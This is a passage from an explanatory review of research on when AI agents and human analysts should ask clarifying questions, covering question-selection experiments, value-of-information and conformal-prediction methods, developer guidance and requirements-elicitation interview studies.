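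The program that never asks helps separate the two effects. It selects shots in much the same way but uses only the uncovered squares, and it scored 0.614. Adding Llama-4-Scout's own questions raised the score to 0.685, and adding better questions raised it to 0.741. Good questions therefore help if the answers are used properly. Questions alone can't identify the board in this game, because there are about a billion possible boards (30 bits) and 15 questions can gain at most 8 bits.

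People did no better with their eight questions than this program did with none. Their questions probably still helped, since pairs who asked more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). But the correlation may also arise because keen players both ask more and aim more carefully.

A third program decided when to ask by checking whether a question would improve the next shot enough to justify delaying it. The weaker models scored highest, at 0.764 and 0.782, when they used all three programs and asked nearly all 15 questions, so asking fewer questions was not better in itself. With all three programs, Llama-4-Scout beat people in 82% of matched comparisons and GPT-5 in 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. GPT-5 gained almost nothing from having programs select its questions and shots.

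The method also worked on *Guess Who?*, where the player must identify one of 100 characters with eight yes/no questions and a single guess. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 62% to 90%, and Llama-4-Scout's from 30% to 72%. In both games, however, a programmer can write code that generates every possible answer, whereas no such code exists for what a manager might want.

### Finding the one missing fact

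A model that can solve a complete problem may still fail to ask the right question when part of the problem is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that each lack exactly one necessary fact. In a simple case, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must work out how many she has now. It should ask how many she had at first. In the logic problems, the model is given rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn" and must determine whether Alice has some other property. In the planning problems, it must find the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks when the position of one is uncertain.

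The best models picked the right question for over 90% of the school mathematics problems, but none reached 50% on logic or planning. The table shows the percentages for three models that reasoned step by step before answering.

| Model | Logic: solves complete problem | Logic: picks missing fact | Planning: solves complete problem | Planning: picks missing fact | Planning: picks it when able to solve the complete problem |
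|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 88.6 | 34.6 | 53.5 | 46.2 | 52.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6 | 36.8 | 69.5 | 34.0 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4o | 76.3 | 31.6 | 14.1 | 16.4 | 35.7 |

The planning results are stronger evidence than the logic results. Even on planning problems they could solve once they had the missing fact, these models picked the right question only about a third to half the time. The logic comparison overstates the models' ability to solve problems, because a complete problem has a yes-or-no answer that a guess gets right half the time, whereas a typical logic problem has dozens of possible questions. Li and colleagues also scored each model on only the logic problems it could solve, and the scores were practically the same. But a problem counted as solvable if the model solved just one complete version of it, so even a tiny model that was guessing kept 96% of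 the problems.

A simple computer search to a depth of ten steps found the right questions in 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems.

Newer models still struggle when several facts are missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to as many as four missing facts and included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. With two facts missing from a logic problem, no model named the right pair more than 40% of the time, and with three missing, none exceeded 20%. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little. They solved the problems when given the missing facts, so the difficulty was in knowing what to ask.

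Naming the whole set at once is a harsh test, because models that ask one question at a time can recover from a bad one. For 12 of 14 models, a bad first question followed by a good second one led to enough information almost as often as a good first question did (within five percentage points). The study also found the same pattern in Twenty Questions as in Battleship. When different models read the same finished series of questions and answers, the stronger ones identified the hidden object more often.

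### What the player already knows

Neither the Battleship task nor *QuestBench* tests whether an asker would notice a gap without help. A Battleship captain knows exactly what is unknown, because the instructions give the size of the grid, the number of ships and the directions in which they can lie. The models' prompt also lists the length of each ship still afloat and tells the models to ask the question that will gain the most information. *QuestBench* tells the model that something may be missing and has it select from a set of possible questions.

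Models may be much more likely to report missing information when the prompt asks about it directly. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues asked models how many facts a logic problem lacked, the models answered "none" for only 0.6% of the incomplete problems. Li and colleagues asked models to solve planning problems and let them answer "not sure". About 42% of the problems lacked a necessary fact, but three leading models, answering without step-by-step reasoning, said "not sure" in only 0.7% to 4.6% of cases. The two studies used different models and problems, so the comparison is loose.

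The assistant with the customer list has to identify the unknowns itself. It calculates that asking about a legal hold gains nothing, because all eight of its candidates ignore holds. Suppose it does consider holds and sees a 5% chance that some of the records are under one. Asking about holds now gains 0.29 bits, but asking whether to sort the list still gains a full bit. The manager can fix the sorting in seconds, while the deleted records may be gone permanently. Expected information gain ignores that difference. Rothe and colleagues point out that an asker who wants more than an accurate picture of the situation also needs a measure of how bad each mistake would be.

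## Deciding whether to ask

The *value of asking* measures a question by how much its answer would improve the result. It is the expected outcome when the asker acts on the answer, minus the expected outcome when it acts now, minus the cost of the question:

$$V(q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\max_x \mathbb{E}[U(x)\mid a] \;-\; \max_x \mathbb{E}[U(x)] \;-\; c$$

Here $x$ is a possible action, $U(x)$ measures how well action $x$ turns out, $a$ is a possible answer, and $c$ is the penalty for asking question $q$. In the first term, the asker can choose a different action for each answer, while in the second it must commit to one action now.

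The idea comes from statistics, where Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer used it in 1961 to decide when an experiment is worth running. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) applies it to conversation and proposes that people ask when their best available action could turn out much worse than what they would do if they knew everything. Doubt should therefore prompt more questions when mistakes are more serious.

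### A five-minute question

Suppose that keeping the wrong customer records would cost 60 minutes of repairs, and that asking which to keep costs 5 minutes. If the assistant's guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing costs $60(1-p)$ minutes on average. Asking pays when this is more than 5, which means when $p$ is below 11/12, or about 92%. The threshold depends heavily on the cost of a mistake:

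| Cost of a wrong guess | Ask when confidence is below |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 10 hours | 99.2% |
| 100 hours | 99.9% |

If there are only two options, the first row means never asking, because the likelier option always has at least an even chance.

If the manager can sort the list in one minute, guessing the order with even odds wastes half a minute on average, so asking a five-minute question about it loses a net 4.5 minutes. If deleting records under a legal hold would create 100 hours of extra work and there is a 5% chance of a hold, asking about holds saves 300 minutes on average and takes 5.

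These figures apply only if the manager answers correctly. If the manager gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking takes 5 + 6 = 11 minutes on average and is worthwhile only when the assistant's confidence is below 82%.

A question can provide a full bit of information and still have no value. Suppose the assistant thinks the manager is equally likely to need the list for Tuesday's meeting or Thursday's, but will finish it today either way. The answer would settle which meeting it is without changing what the assistant does, so asking would only waste five minutes.

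*Value of Information* (2026) turns the formula into a procedure for language models. Before each turn, the model estimates the net value of each candidate question. It asks the one with the highest value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts. Because the procedure looks only one question ahead, it can stop too soon. For example, half of a password is useless by itself, so a model that values each half separately would never ask for either.

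There is some evidence that choosing questions by their estimated value works better than choosing them by information gain. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate the value of its questions while answering ambiguous queries and planning household tasks. It succeeded more often, with fewer questions, than models that used information gain. On the household tasks, it satisfied people's preferences 13–15% better than a model specially trained to ask, and asked a fifth as many questions. Information gain is still a usable substitute where stakes are hard to estimate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on it and raised success by 3.7%, with an average of 0.3 extra steps.

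### Confidence that matches the record

The 92% rule works only if an assistant that reports 95% confidence is right about 95% of the time. If it is right only 80% of the time, guessing wastes 12 minutes on average, but the assistant will still guess instead of asking a question that takes five minutes.

An earlier method, KnowNo, gets around this by setting the threshold from past cases. Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced it in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) for robots that a language model directs. One of their examples is a robot that has to put "the bowl" in a microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. The method has four steps:

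1. The researchers collect practice situations in which they know the right action.
2. In each one, the model lists several possible actions and gives each a probability. The researchers record the probability it gave to the right one.
3. They set a cut-off low enough that the right action would usually have passed it. With 99 practice situations and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest of the recorded probabilities.
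4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action that passes the cut-off. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

The technique, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the actions kept will include the right one at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are very inaccurate, because a poor model gets a lower cut-off, so it keeps more actions and asks more often.

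The guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the practice ones, so it doesn't extend to a chemistry laboratory if the robot practised in one kitchen. For the robot to act correctly, the person must also answer correctly, and the right action must be on the list (KnowNo adds an option for "none of these"). The 90% is an average over situations, so the robot could nearly always be right about sponges and much less often about bowls.

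KnowNo also relies on whoever sets the target error rate to account for how serious the mistakes are. A 10% error rate may be fine for choosing between two sponges and is plainly too high for decisions about putting metal in a microwave, but the same target covers both. If an agent had information about how harmful each mistake would be, it could set a separate target for each kind of decision, though it would need enough practice cases of each kind.

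### Searching before asking

The assistant might find the answer without asking the manager, for instance in notes from the last time someone cleaned the list. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search records, ask a person, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on the missing information.

The agent doesn't know whether the answer is in the records. Let $p$ be the probability that it is, and $\alpha$ the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

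$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

In an experiment with AI agents, Wang and colleagues set the probability that the answer is there to be found at $p = 0.3$, and the probability that a search finds it if it is there at $\alpha = 0.8$. The first search then succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. If it fails, the answer probably isn't there, and a second search has about a 6% chance of succeeding.

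Suppose a search takes one minute and the manager is free to answer at once. The first search saves an average of 24% of five minutes, or 1.2 minutes, which just covers its cost. A second would save only 0.3 minutes. The assistant should therefore search once and then ask, at an average cost of 4.8 minutes, unless it is at least 92% sure of its guess. (Guessing is an addition here. The agents that Wang and colleagues model never act on a guess, and the researchers leave that option to future work.)

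An agent can also keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Whether it should ask before searching depends on how much the question disturbs the person. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent with nothing else to do asks at once if the disturbance is no more than 1.5 times as bad as a period of delay. It asks after one failed search if the disturbance is 3 times as bad, and after three failed searches if it is 8 times as bad.

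Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with other work to do can have more reason to ask right away than an agent with none. For example, an agent buying a part may not know the longest acceptable delivery time. If it still has to calculate what each supplier would charge including shipping, it should ask right away and do the calculations while it waits. Searching earlier orders for the answer would delay the calculations, but waiting for a reply doesn't. An agent that has finished its calculations should search the earlier orders first, because it may have to sit idle after asking. In one numerical example, having a single unit of work left raises the chance that the person has to answer, from 50% to 75%, and this is still the most efficient way to run the task. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses people's time.

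### Several agents and one person

Wang and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that stop at the same moment to question the same developer. One asks which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and the other asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. While the developer answers one agent, the other waits.

The obvious solution is to give each question a score for urgency and answer the highest first, but no score that looks at one task at a time always gives the right order. The researchers show this with three tasks:

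| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the answer is in the records |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total loss of 6.100 against 6.135. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, for a loss of 7.360 against 7.650. While the person answers B, A's agent can search for its own answer, and three times in four it finds one, which leaves the person free to answer C. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C in the queue. A and B are the same in both cases, so scoring each task on its own can't give the right order in both.

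Finding the best plan for every combination of tasks quickly becomes too slow. Wang and colleagues instead solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair, and treat the difference as the loss from sharing the person. For example, suppose the person is available half the time and two agents can only wait for answers, losing 4 and 1 per period of delay. The less urgent agent waits two extra periods on average, so the loss from sharing is 2. Adding these losses over all pairs gives an estimate for the whole set.

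In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method cost an average of 18% less than always asking with the most urgent first, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order. Its average cost was only 1.1% lower than when each agent weighed searching against asking by itself. With so few tasks, most of the benefit comes from weighing the two options, not from coordinating the agents. The advantage of coordination grew to 12.1% with 48 tasks.

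The experiment with real language models was smaller, with ten sets of four purchasing tasks in each of four conditions. When searching was expensive, coordination made no difference if the person was always available, but saved an average of 11.2% if the person was available a quarter of the time. The savings varied a lot from set to set, but the average was close to the 9.4% the model had predicted.

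The method requires estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the person is free. In four-task simulations where the estimate of the person's availability was 20 percentage points too low, the method did slightly worse than uncoordinated agents. It also assumes that the person answers one question at a time and is always right.

### Early and late answers

An answer can also lose value while the agent works, because the agent may build on a wrong assumption before receiving it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by removing a piece of information from 84 task variants and supplying it at a fixed point in the work, without waiting for the agent to ask. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of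 repairs to real programs. An "input" is information such as which data source to use.

| Tasks and missing information | Known from the start | Told at 10% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
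| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

On the short tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it halfway through was barely better than never learning it. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so "at 10%" means after the first action or two.

The abstract says that putting off any kind of clarification past the midpoint is worse than never asking. The results for software repairs contradict this, since even at 90% an answer about the goal, the input or a constraint was clearly better than none. Gulati and colleagues reason that an answer can only help with the part of the work that the agent hasn't yet committed to. Code is easy to rewrite, which may be why late answers still helped there. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of model and task, so small differences mean little. (That presumably explains how a model could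 do better when told at 10% than when it knew from the start.)

The experiment measures how much an answer helps, without counting the interruption or whether the agent would soon have found the information itself. The researchers mention the latter as a reason not to ask too early. Even so, the experiment supports asking about the goal before doing anything else. When Gulati and colleagues let models decide for themselves whether and when to ask on another set of tasks, only two models asked questions, and their first questions came 43% and 50% of the way through on average.

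### Interrupting or stating an assumption

Many users would prefer an assistant that does the task and reports what it assumed. People who run several agents can't give each one their full attention, and may not be at their desks when a question arrives. Wang and colleagues cite an internal Anthropic study in which employees had built tools to sort through competing requests from their agents. A finished draft can also be easier to react to than an abstract question.

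The case for interrupting with a question is that people don't always read the agent's list of assumptions, and may read it only after a wrong assumption has caused harm. The agent may also have spent an hour building on a mistake that a one-sentence question could have prevented.

Both sides can be right, depending on how likely the person is to catch a wrong assumption and how cheaply the agent can then fix it. Return to the mistake that costs 60 minutes and the question that costs 5. Suppose that reading a stated assumption takes 1 minute, and that a manager who spots an error straight away can have it fixed for 10 minutes instead of 60. The best choice then depends on the assistant's confidence:

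| | Manager catches every wrong assumption | Manager catches half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | below 60% | below 89% |
| State the assumption and proceed | 60–98% | 89–96% |
| Guess silently | above 98% | above 96% |

Stating assumptions is best over a wide range when the manager is attentive, but hardly ever worth doing when the manager isn't. If an action is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a record, catching the error afterwards doesn't help, so the 92% rule applies again.

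Grouping questions reduces the time lost to interruptions. If a question asked alone takes five minutes, four for the interruption and one for the answer, three questions in a single message take 7 minutes instead of 15. This favours an assistant that reads the whole task and collects its questions before starting, though some questions may occur to it only later.

### What developers tell their models

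OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to use judgment, and neither sets a numerical threshold for when to ask a clarifying question. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, says that models should use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), compares the new version with the old one. By this account, a model facing an ambiguous request should cover all the readings if it can. It should check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection, or who might want to take up a new opportunity. Otherwise, it should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. Covering every reading works for a question with two possible answers, but a manager who received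 eight versions of the customer list would have been better off answering three questions.

The new text also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. This limits how far a model can rely on a confident guess, even one that is usually right.

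OpenAI moved its rule about controlling side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can, which makes interruptions easier to switch off. Mowshowitz regrets the change but notes that it may make little practical difference. Asking is most valuable before actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had singled out as possibly hard to reverse and needing extra care.

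Anthropic's constitution is closer to this section's calculations. It says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, and tells Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as asking a question while continuing to work, or making its choices clear and reversible. It also says that a pause is usually most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.

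In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that on the most complex tasks, its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and in some of those cases the agent could presumably have asked first. The figures come from early 2026 and can't show whether the questions were worth asking, or how often the agent guessed silently and nobody noticed.

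## How people draw out unstated requirements

In conversation, asking a clarifying question takes so little effort that people do it every minute or two. For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues recorded relatives and friends talking in 12 languages, including Dutch, Mandarin and Argentine Sign Language. They looked for what linguists call *repair*, where a listener signals trouble so that the speaker can fix it, and found 2,053 cases in 48.5 hours, or one every 1.4 minutes.

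Listeners in all 12 languages mostly used the same three kinds of signal. They used "Huh?" to show only that something went wrong, "Who?" to identify the part that was unclear, and "She had a boy?" to offer a guess for the speaker to confirm. "Huh?" takes the listener the least effort, but people tended to choose the most specific signal they could. They used "Huh?" and its equivalents mainly when there was noise, when two people spoke at once, or when the listener was busy with something else. If one attempt failed, the next was usually more specific. On average, the signal and the fix together were about as long as the remark that caused the trouble.

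An assistant with the customer list has the same choice. "Sorry?" makes the manager repeat the whole request, "Which record should I keep?" needs a short answer, and "Keep the latest?" needs only a yes.

The count includes only trouble that the listener noticed, and much of that was probably trouble with hearing, which is hard to miss. The count leaves out people who heard every word but confidently misunderstood, because they had no reason to say "Huh?"

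### When an analyst misunderstands a customer

*Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) examines misunderstandings about what software should do. One of the researchers played the analyst in 34 interviews with 18 people, who each brought one or more ideas for a new system. Eleven were experts in fields such as medicine, agronomy and real estate, and seven were software engineers. The analyst worked without a fixed list of questions and noted every remark that seemed ambiguous. The researchers later collected 232 of these remarks from the notes and tapes.

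They describe understanding in terms of four conditions:

- **Articulated:** the customer has put the information into words.
- **Interpretable:** the analyst can give those words a meaning.
- **Acceptable:** the meaning fits what the analyst already believes about the system's goals, its other requirements, the customer's field and how the system could work.
- **Accessible:** the analyst has taken in what the customer meant. This requires the intended meaning to be both interpretable and acceptable.

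One customer wanted an app that showed how long the next bus would take to arrive, and also where the bus was. The analyst understood the request but couldn't accept it at first, not seeing why anyone who knew the waiting time would need the location. The analyst accepted it once the customer explained that the location would show whether the bus was far away or stuck in traffic, in which case it might be better to travel another way.

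Different failures of these conditions produce different kinds of trouble:

| Kind of trouble | What the analyst experiences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear words | No meaning comes to mind | An app that recolours walls "taking light into account" |
| Meaning that doesn't fit | The words make sense but clash with something else | The location of the bus |
| Several meanings | More than one reading fits | "Areas", which could be geographical or thematic |
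| Detected misreading | A wrong reading comes to mind but doesn't fit | "Create" a character in a fitness game, where the customer meant "become" |
| Undetected misreading | A wrong reading comes to mind and fits | "Change" in a baby swing |

All but the last give the analyst a reason to ask. (The researchers add a harmless case, in which the listener picks the right reading without noticing that there was another, as with "bank" in "I went to the bank to open an account".)

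An analyst can easily misread a requirement without noticing. In one case, a customer wanted an automatic baby swing and said, "I want something that can change", because novelty in the movement relaxed her daughter. The analyst took this to mean a change in frequency, which seemed sensible for a swing, and didn't ask. When they later discussed the controls, the customer mentioned choosing "three in this direction, two in this direction", which showed that she had meant a change in direction. If they hadn't discussed the controls, the analyst might have written a requirement that was clear but wrong.

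In another interview, an art historian wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. He knew that many of the pictures he needed existed only on paper, in specialised photo libraries, but he didn't mention this because he didn't think it mattered. The analyst assumed that the pictures were digital and asked whether they were .jpg or .tiff files. The art historian asked if this was important, then replied, "Well, a digital archive does not exist!"

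The analyst asked that question without being prompted by an ambiguous remark. It worked because it contained the analyst's mistaken assumption, and the customer couldn't name a format without noticing the mistake. If the analyst had asked "Do you have access to the pictures?", the customer could have truthfully said yes, and the analyst would have gone on designing software for files that nobody had.

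The third case involved a smart elevator. The customer and the analyst discussed its functions and safety in some detail, but neither mentioned certification because neither was aware of the issue at the time. There was no remark to misunderstand and no assumption that a question could bring out. The manager and the assistant were in the same position with the legal hold. Ferrari and colleagues say the analyst has to fill gaps like this from another source, such as a document or someone else who knows the field.

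Sometimes an odd remark shows that another source is needed. A mechanical engineer said that a new rule required him to ask every seller of a component for an offer. The analyst thought this was impossible in practice and asked about it. The engineer didn't know what the rule said, so the next step was to get a copy of it.

### What a noticed ambiguity leads to

Ferrari and colleagues argue that ambiguity, a defect in written requirements, is often useful in interviews. When the analyst asks about a puzzling remark, the customer's answer tends to include things they hadn't thought to say. For instance, a physician wanted software to stop general practitioners from sending patients to dermatologists unnecessarily. He then complained that the general practitioners often prescribed the wrong drug, which didn't fit that goal. When the analyst pointed this out, the physician hesitated for ten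 seconds, then said that the main objective was really to help general practitioners recognise when a condition could be severe.

By the researchers' count, ambiguities led to some new knowledge in 91% of cases with software engineers and 96% of cases with the other experts. This knowledge was mostly about requirements for the engineers and mostly about their own field for the others.

The researchers warn against drawing general conclusions from these numbers, which they describe as merely informative. The same people ran the interviews, invented the categories and sorted the remarks into them. They also define undisclosed knowledge broadly enough to include any idea the customer had expressed badly, so learning that "areas" meant geographical areas counts as a discovery. By that definition, nearly every successful clarification reveals undisclosed knowledge, so the high percentages are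 not very surprising. The physician's case is better evidence because the answer went well beyond the words that prompted the question.

When a misreading goes undetected, the analyst sees nothing to ask about, and the customer sees no reason to repeat what they have already said. Misreadings that came to light later in the same interview made up 1% of the ambiguities with software engineers and 7% with the other experts, but it is unknown how many more went unnoticed. The researchers suspect that they caught more with the second group because those interviews were longer and the analyst had by then learned to look for misreadings.

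The analyst's best defence was to summarise what the customer had said and let the customer correct it. This has the same form as "She had a boy?", except that the listener asks without suspecting a misunderstanding. "So the swing should speed up and slow down?" would probably have settled the matter in one exchange. But a summary can only contain what the analyst has understood or assumed, so it would still have left out the smart elevator's certification.

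### Methods that don't wait for a puzzling remark

In a scenario, the customer or the analyst works through one concrete use of the system step by step. The discussion of the swing's controls became a scenario by accident. In another interview, a hospital statistician explained that patients look on the hospital's website for the number to book a check-up. The analyst pictured a patient doing this and wondered how they would know which hospital to look up. The answer was that their doctor recommends one. A general description can skip such a step, but someone imagining the whole process will probably notice that it's missing.

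The person being interviewed may not have a scenario to offer. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) tested a chatbot that interviews people about the software they want. It asked one participant to walk through how a customer would make a booking. The participant wrote, "I'm not really sure, could you help me with that?", and the chatbot supplied a scenario of its own. That keeps the interview moving, but agreeing to a plausible scenario is weaker evidence of what someone wants than a scenario they describe themselves.

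A checklist can prompt a question even when nobody is puzzled. A line for certification would have prompted the right question about the elevator, if whoever wrote the checklist had met the problem before. Some items help even with problems that nobody has met. For example, Korn and colleagues' chatbot sometimes ended by asking who else might have valuable insights into the project. In the customer list example, that question might lead the assistant to the legal department.

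Prototypes let people react to a design instead of describing one. At DNV, the ship inspection company, designers held video calls in which surveyors tried out parts of the new software, sometimes with exact instructions and sometimes with only a task. The designers could see whether a surveyor found the right menu, but the surveyor was at a computer rather than on a ship's deck.

Sporsem and colleagues interviewed nine people at the company, including four developers and three surveyors. During their 80-odd hours of observation, they also crawled through storage tanks and climbed crane towers with the surveyors. Several things came up that the workshop and the tests had missed:

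- Surveyors often had short, unpredictable breaks, for instance while the crew measured gas in a tank before anyone could enter. They were supposed to use these breaks to record defects in the software. It took too many taps, and the names of the ship's parts didn't always make sense to them, so they took photographs or wrote notes by hand. The software worked as designed.
- A survey began with coffee on the bridge, where the surveyor and the captain negotiated what could be inspected that day. They pointed at drawings and checklists on the surveyor's screen or on paper. The developers had no idea that their software played a part in this conversation, and the surveyors thought of it as too informal to mention.
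- Minutes after boarding one ship, a surveyor decided to check every light certified for explosive surroundings, and went on to find numerous other problems. No checklist had told him to. He called it a "gut feeling", based on experience and on what he had noticed as he came aboard.

The researchers conclude that it is better to support some of this expertise than to turn it into software, and that watching people work is as useful for understanding the work as for identifying features.

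Watching also has drawbacks. Developers lose working time, need travel and protective equipment, and may visit on an uneventful day. People can also behave differently when watched. Sporsem and colleagues argue that a few days on board could have saved many hours of development. That seems plausible given what they saw, but they didn't measure it, and the observers were researchers, not the developers who would have had to use the findings.

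### Interviews conducted by language models

A chatbot can interview hundreds of people for less than an analyst would charge to interview a few, so the quality of its questions matters. Its individual questions compare well with those of people who have had some training. In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) took 20 moments from real interviews about finding things such as apartments and hiking trails, and had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write the next question for each. Raters scored its questions slightly higher than the human interviewers' for relevance, clarity and informativeness, but the differences could have been due to chance.

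The model did better when the researchers told it which common mistake to avoid, such as accepting an unclear answer without asking about it. In that condition, raters preferred its question to a human analyst's in 87 of 128 pairs. Only one analyst wrote the human questions. The raters read the questions but nobody answered them, so the study can't show which ones would have drawn out more information.

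It also suggests that human interviewers often pass over unclear points. The analyst reviewed 30 questions from the interviews and judged that the interviewer had done so in 20 cases. GPT-4o counted 16, and its judgments matched the analyst's in only 60% of the cases, so neither count is very reliable.

Chatbots can ask more questions than people do over a whole interview. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview about times they had needed help with their studies. The interviewer was either a trained person with some interviewing experience or a small language model. In about the same time, the model asked more than twice as many questions and collected about 65% more text. Only students interviewed by the model skipped questions. Raters found no difference in how specific the answers were, though the study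 was too small to rule out a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Both kinds of interviewer used a prepared guide, so the model didn't have to work out which subjects to raise.

Models can also help a human interviewer. *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026) tests a system in which a model writes the script, ticks off topics during the call and suggests follow-up questions on request. The researchers compared 21 untrained interviewers who had this help with 22 who took a short course on interviewing instead.

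| | AI help, no training | Training, no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Topics covered | 9.6 | 14.5 |
| Follow-up questions per topic | 3.43 | 1.15 |
| Share of scripted questions covered | 86% | 69% |

The assisted interviewers went deeper into fewer topics. This may be partly because the model built their scripts around only seven or eight topics. The comparison also mixes the effects of the AI and the training, as the researchers point out. A bigger worry for unstated requirements is that the system kept the topics the interviewer knew best and dropped unfamiliar ones. This presumably makes the conversation smoother, but the dropped topics are more likely to include a requirement the interviewer would never have thought of.

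### How many requirements the models find

Korn and colleagues had a GPT-4o chatbot conduct 33 interviews with students who played the owner of a hair salon or a chain of ski resorts. With a three-sentence prompt, the chatbot fully drew out 61% of the requirements and partly drew out another 13%. A much longer prompt with detailed interviewing advice did no better. The students who rated the interviews saw about as many common mistakes as in 18 earlier interviews by trained students, but the researchers had no figure for how many requirements the trained students drew out.

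The 61% probably overstates the chatbot's ability to draw out unstated requirements. The students had read a description of their role that contained the requirements, so the chatbot only had to raise the right subject. The art historian had no such description to remind him that his archive was on paper.

About 60% of the questions under the short prompt built on what the person had already said. A quarter of those introduced a new idea, such as appointment reminders or a loyalty programme. Such suggestions can remind customers of a need they forgot to mention, but can also make them ask for something they didn't need before. Korn and colleagues noticed that the suggestions sometimes steered the conversation. When someone seemed short of time, the chatbot could also end the interview early, without a summary or the question about who else to consult.

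A harder test gave much lower figures. For *ReqElicitGym*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) took 101 descriptions of websites, removed about six details from each, and had seven models interview a simulated user to recover them. The user, also a language model, answered relevant questions but never volunteered anything. The interviewer could ask one question at a time, for up to 20 turns. The table shows how the models did without step-by-step reasoning.

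| Model | Turns per interview | Details found | How users interact with the site | Content | Visual style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 48% | 46% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 31% | 23% | under 1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 21% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 20% | 19% | under 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 12% | 16% | under 1% |
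| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 8% | 12% | under 1% |

GPT-5.2 used nearly all its turns but found only roughly one detail in eight, so asking more questions was not enough. Most other models stopped early, with most details still missing. Step-by-step reasoning made the questions more targeted, but it also led several models to stop sooner, and DeepSeek's share of details found fell from 32% to 19%. These models are all several generations old.

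The most telling column is visual style, where the models almost never found out how the user wanted the site to look, although that is an ordinary thing to ask about a website. A checklist of the three types of detail would at least have prompted the models to ask. Jin and colleagues suggest something similar, a structured map of the kinds of requirement a project can have, which the model would work through during the interview.

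They also report that models mostly asked for new information and seldom asked what an earlier remark meant, and that the second kind of question was less productive. The test's design partly explains this result. The researchers had deleted the details from the description, so there was often no puzzling remark to ask about, and the simulated user had no hidden purposes like those that came out when the analyst asked about the bus. The test also gives no credit for sensible questions about things that aren't on the list, which a real customer might have welcomed.

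These differences make it hard to compare the 32% with Korn and colleagues' 61%. Neither study had human analysts look for the same requirements, so neither shows whether people would have done better. *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (Hymel and Johnson, 2025) compared a model with a human expert working under a time limit. Evaluators rated the model's requirements as better aligned and about 10% more complete, though the completeness result is less certain. Both researchers work for Crowdbotics, a software company, and the evaluation covered the finished requirements, not the interviewing.

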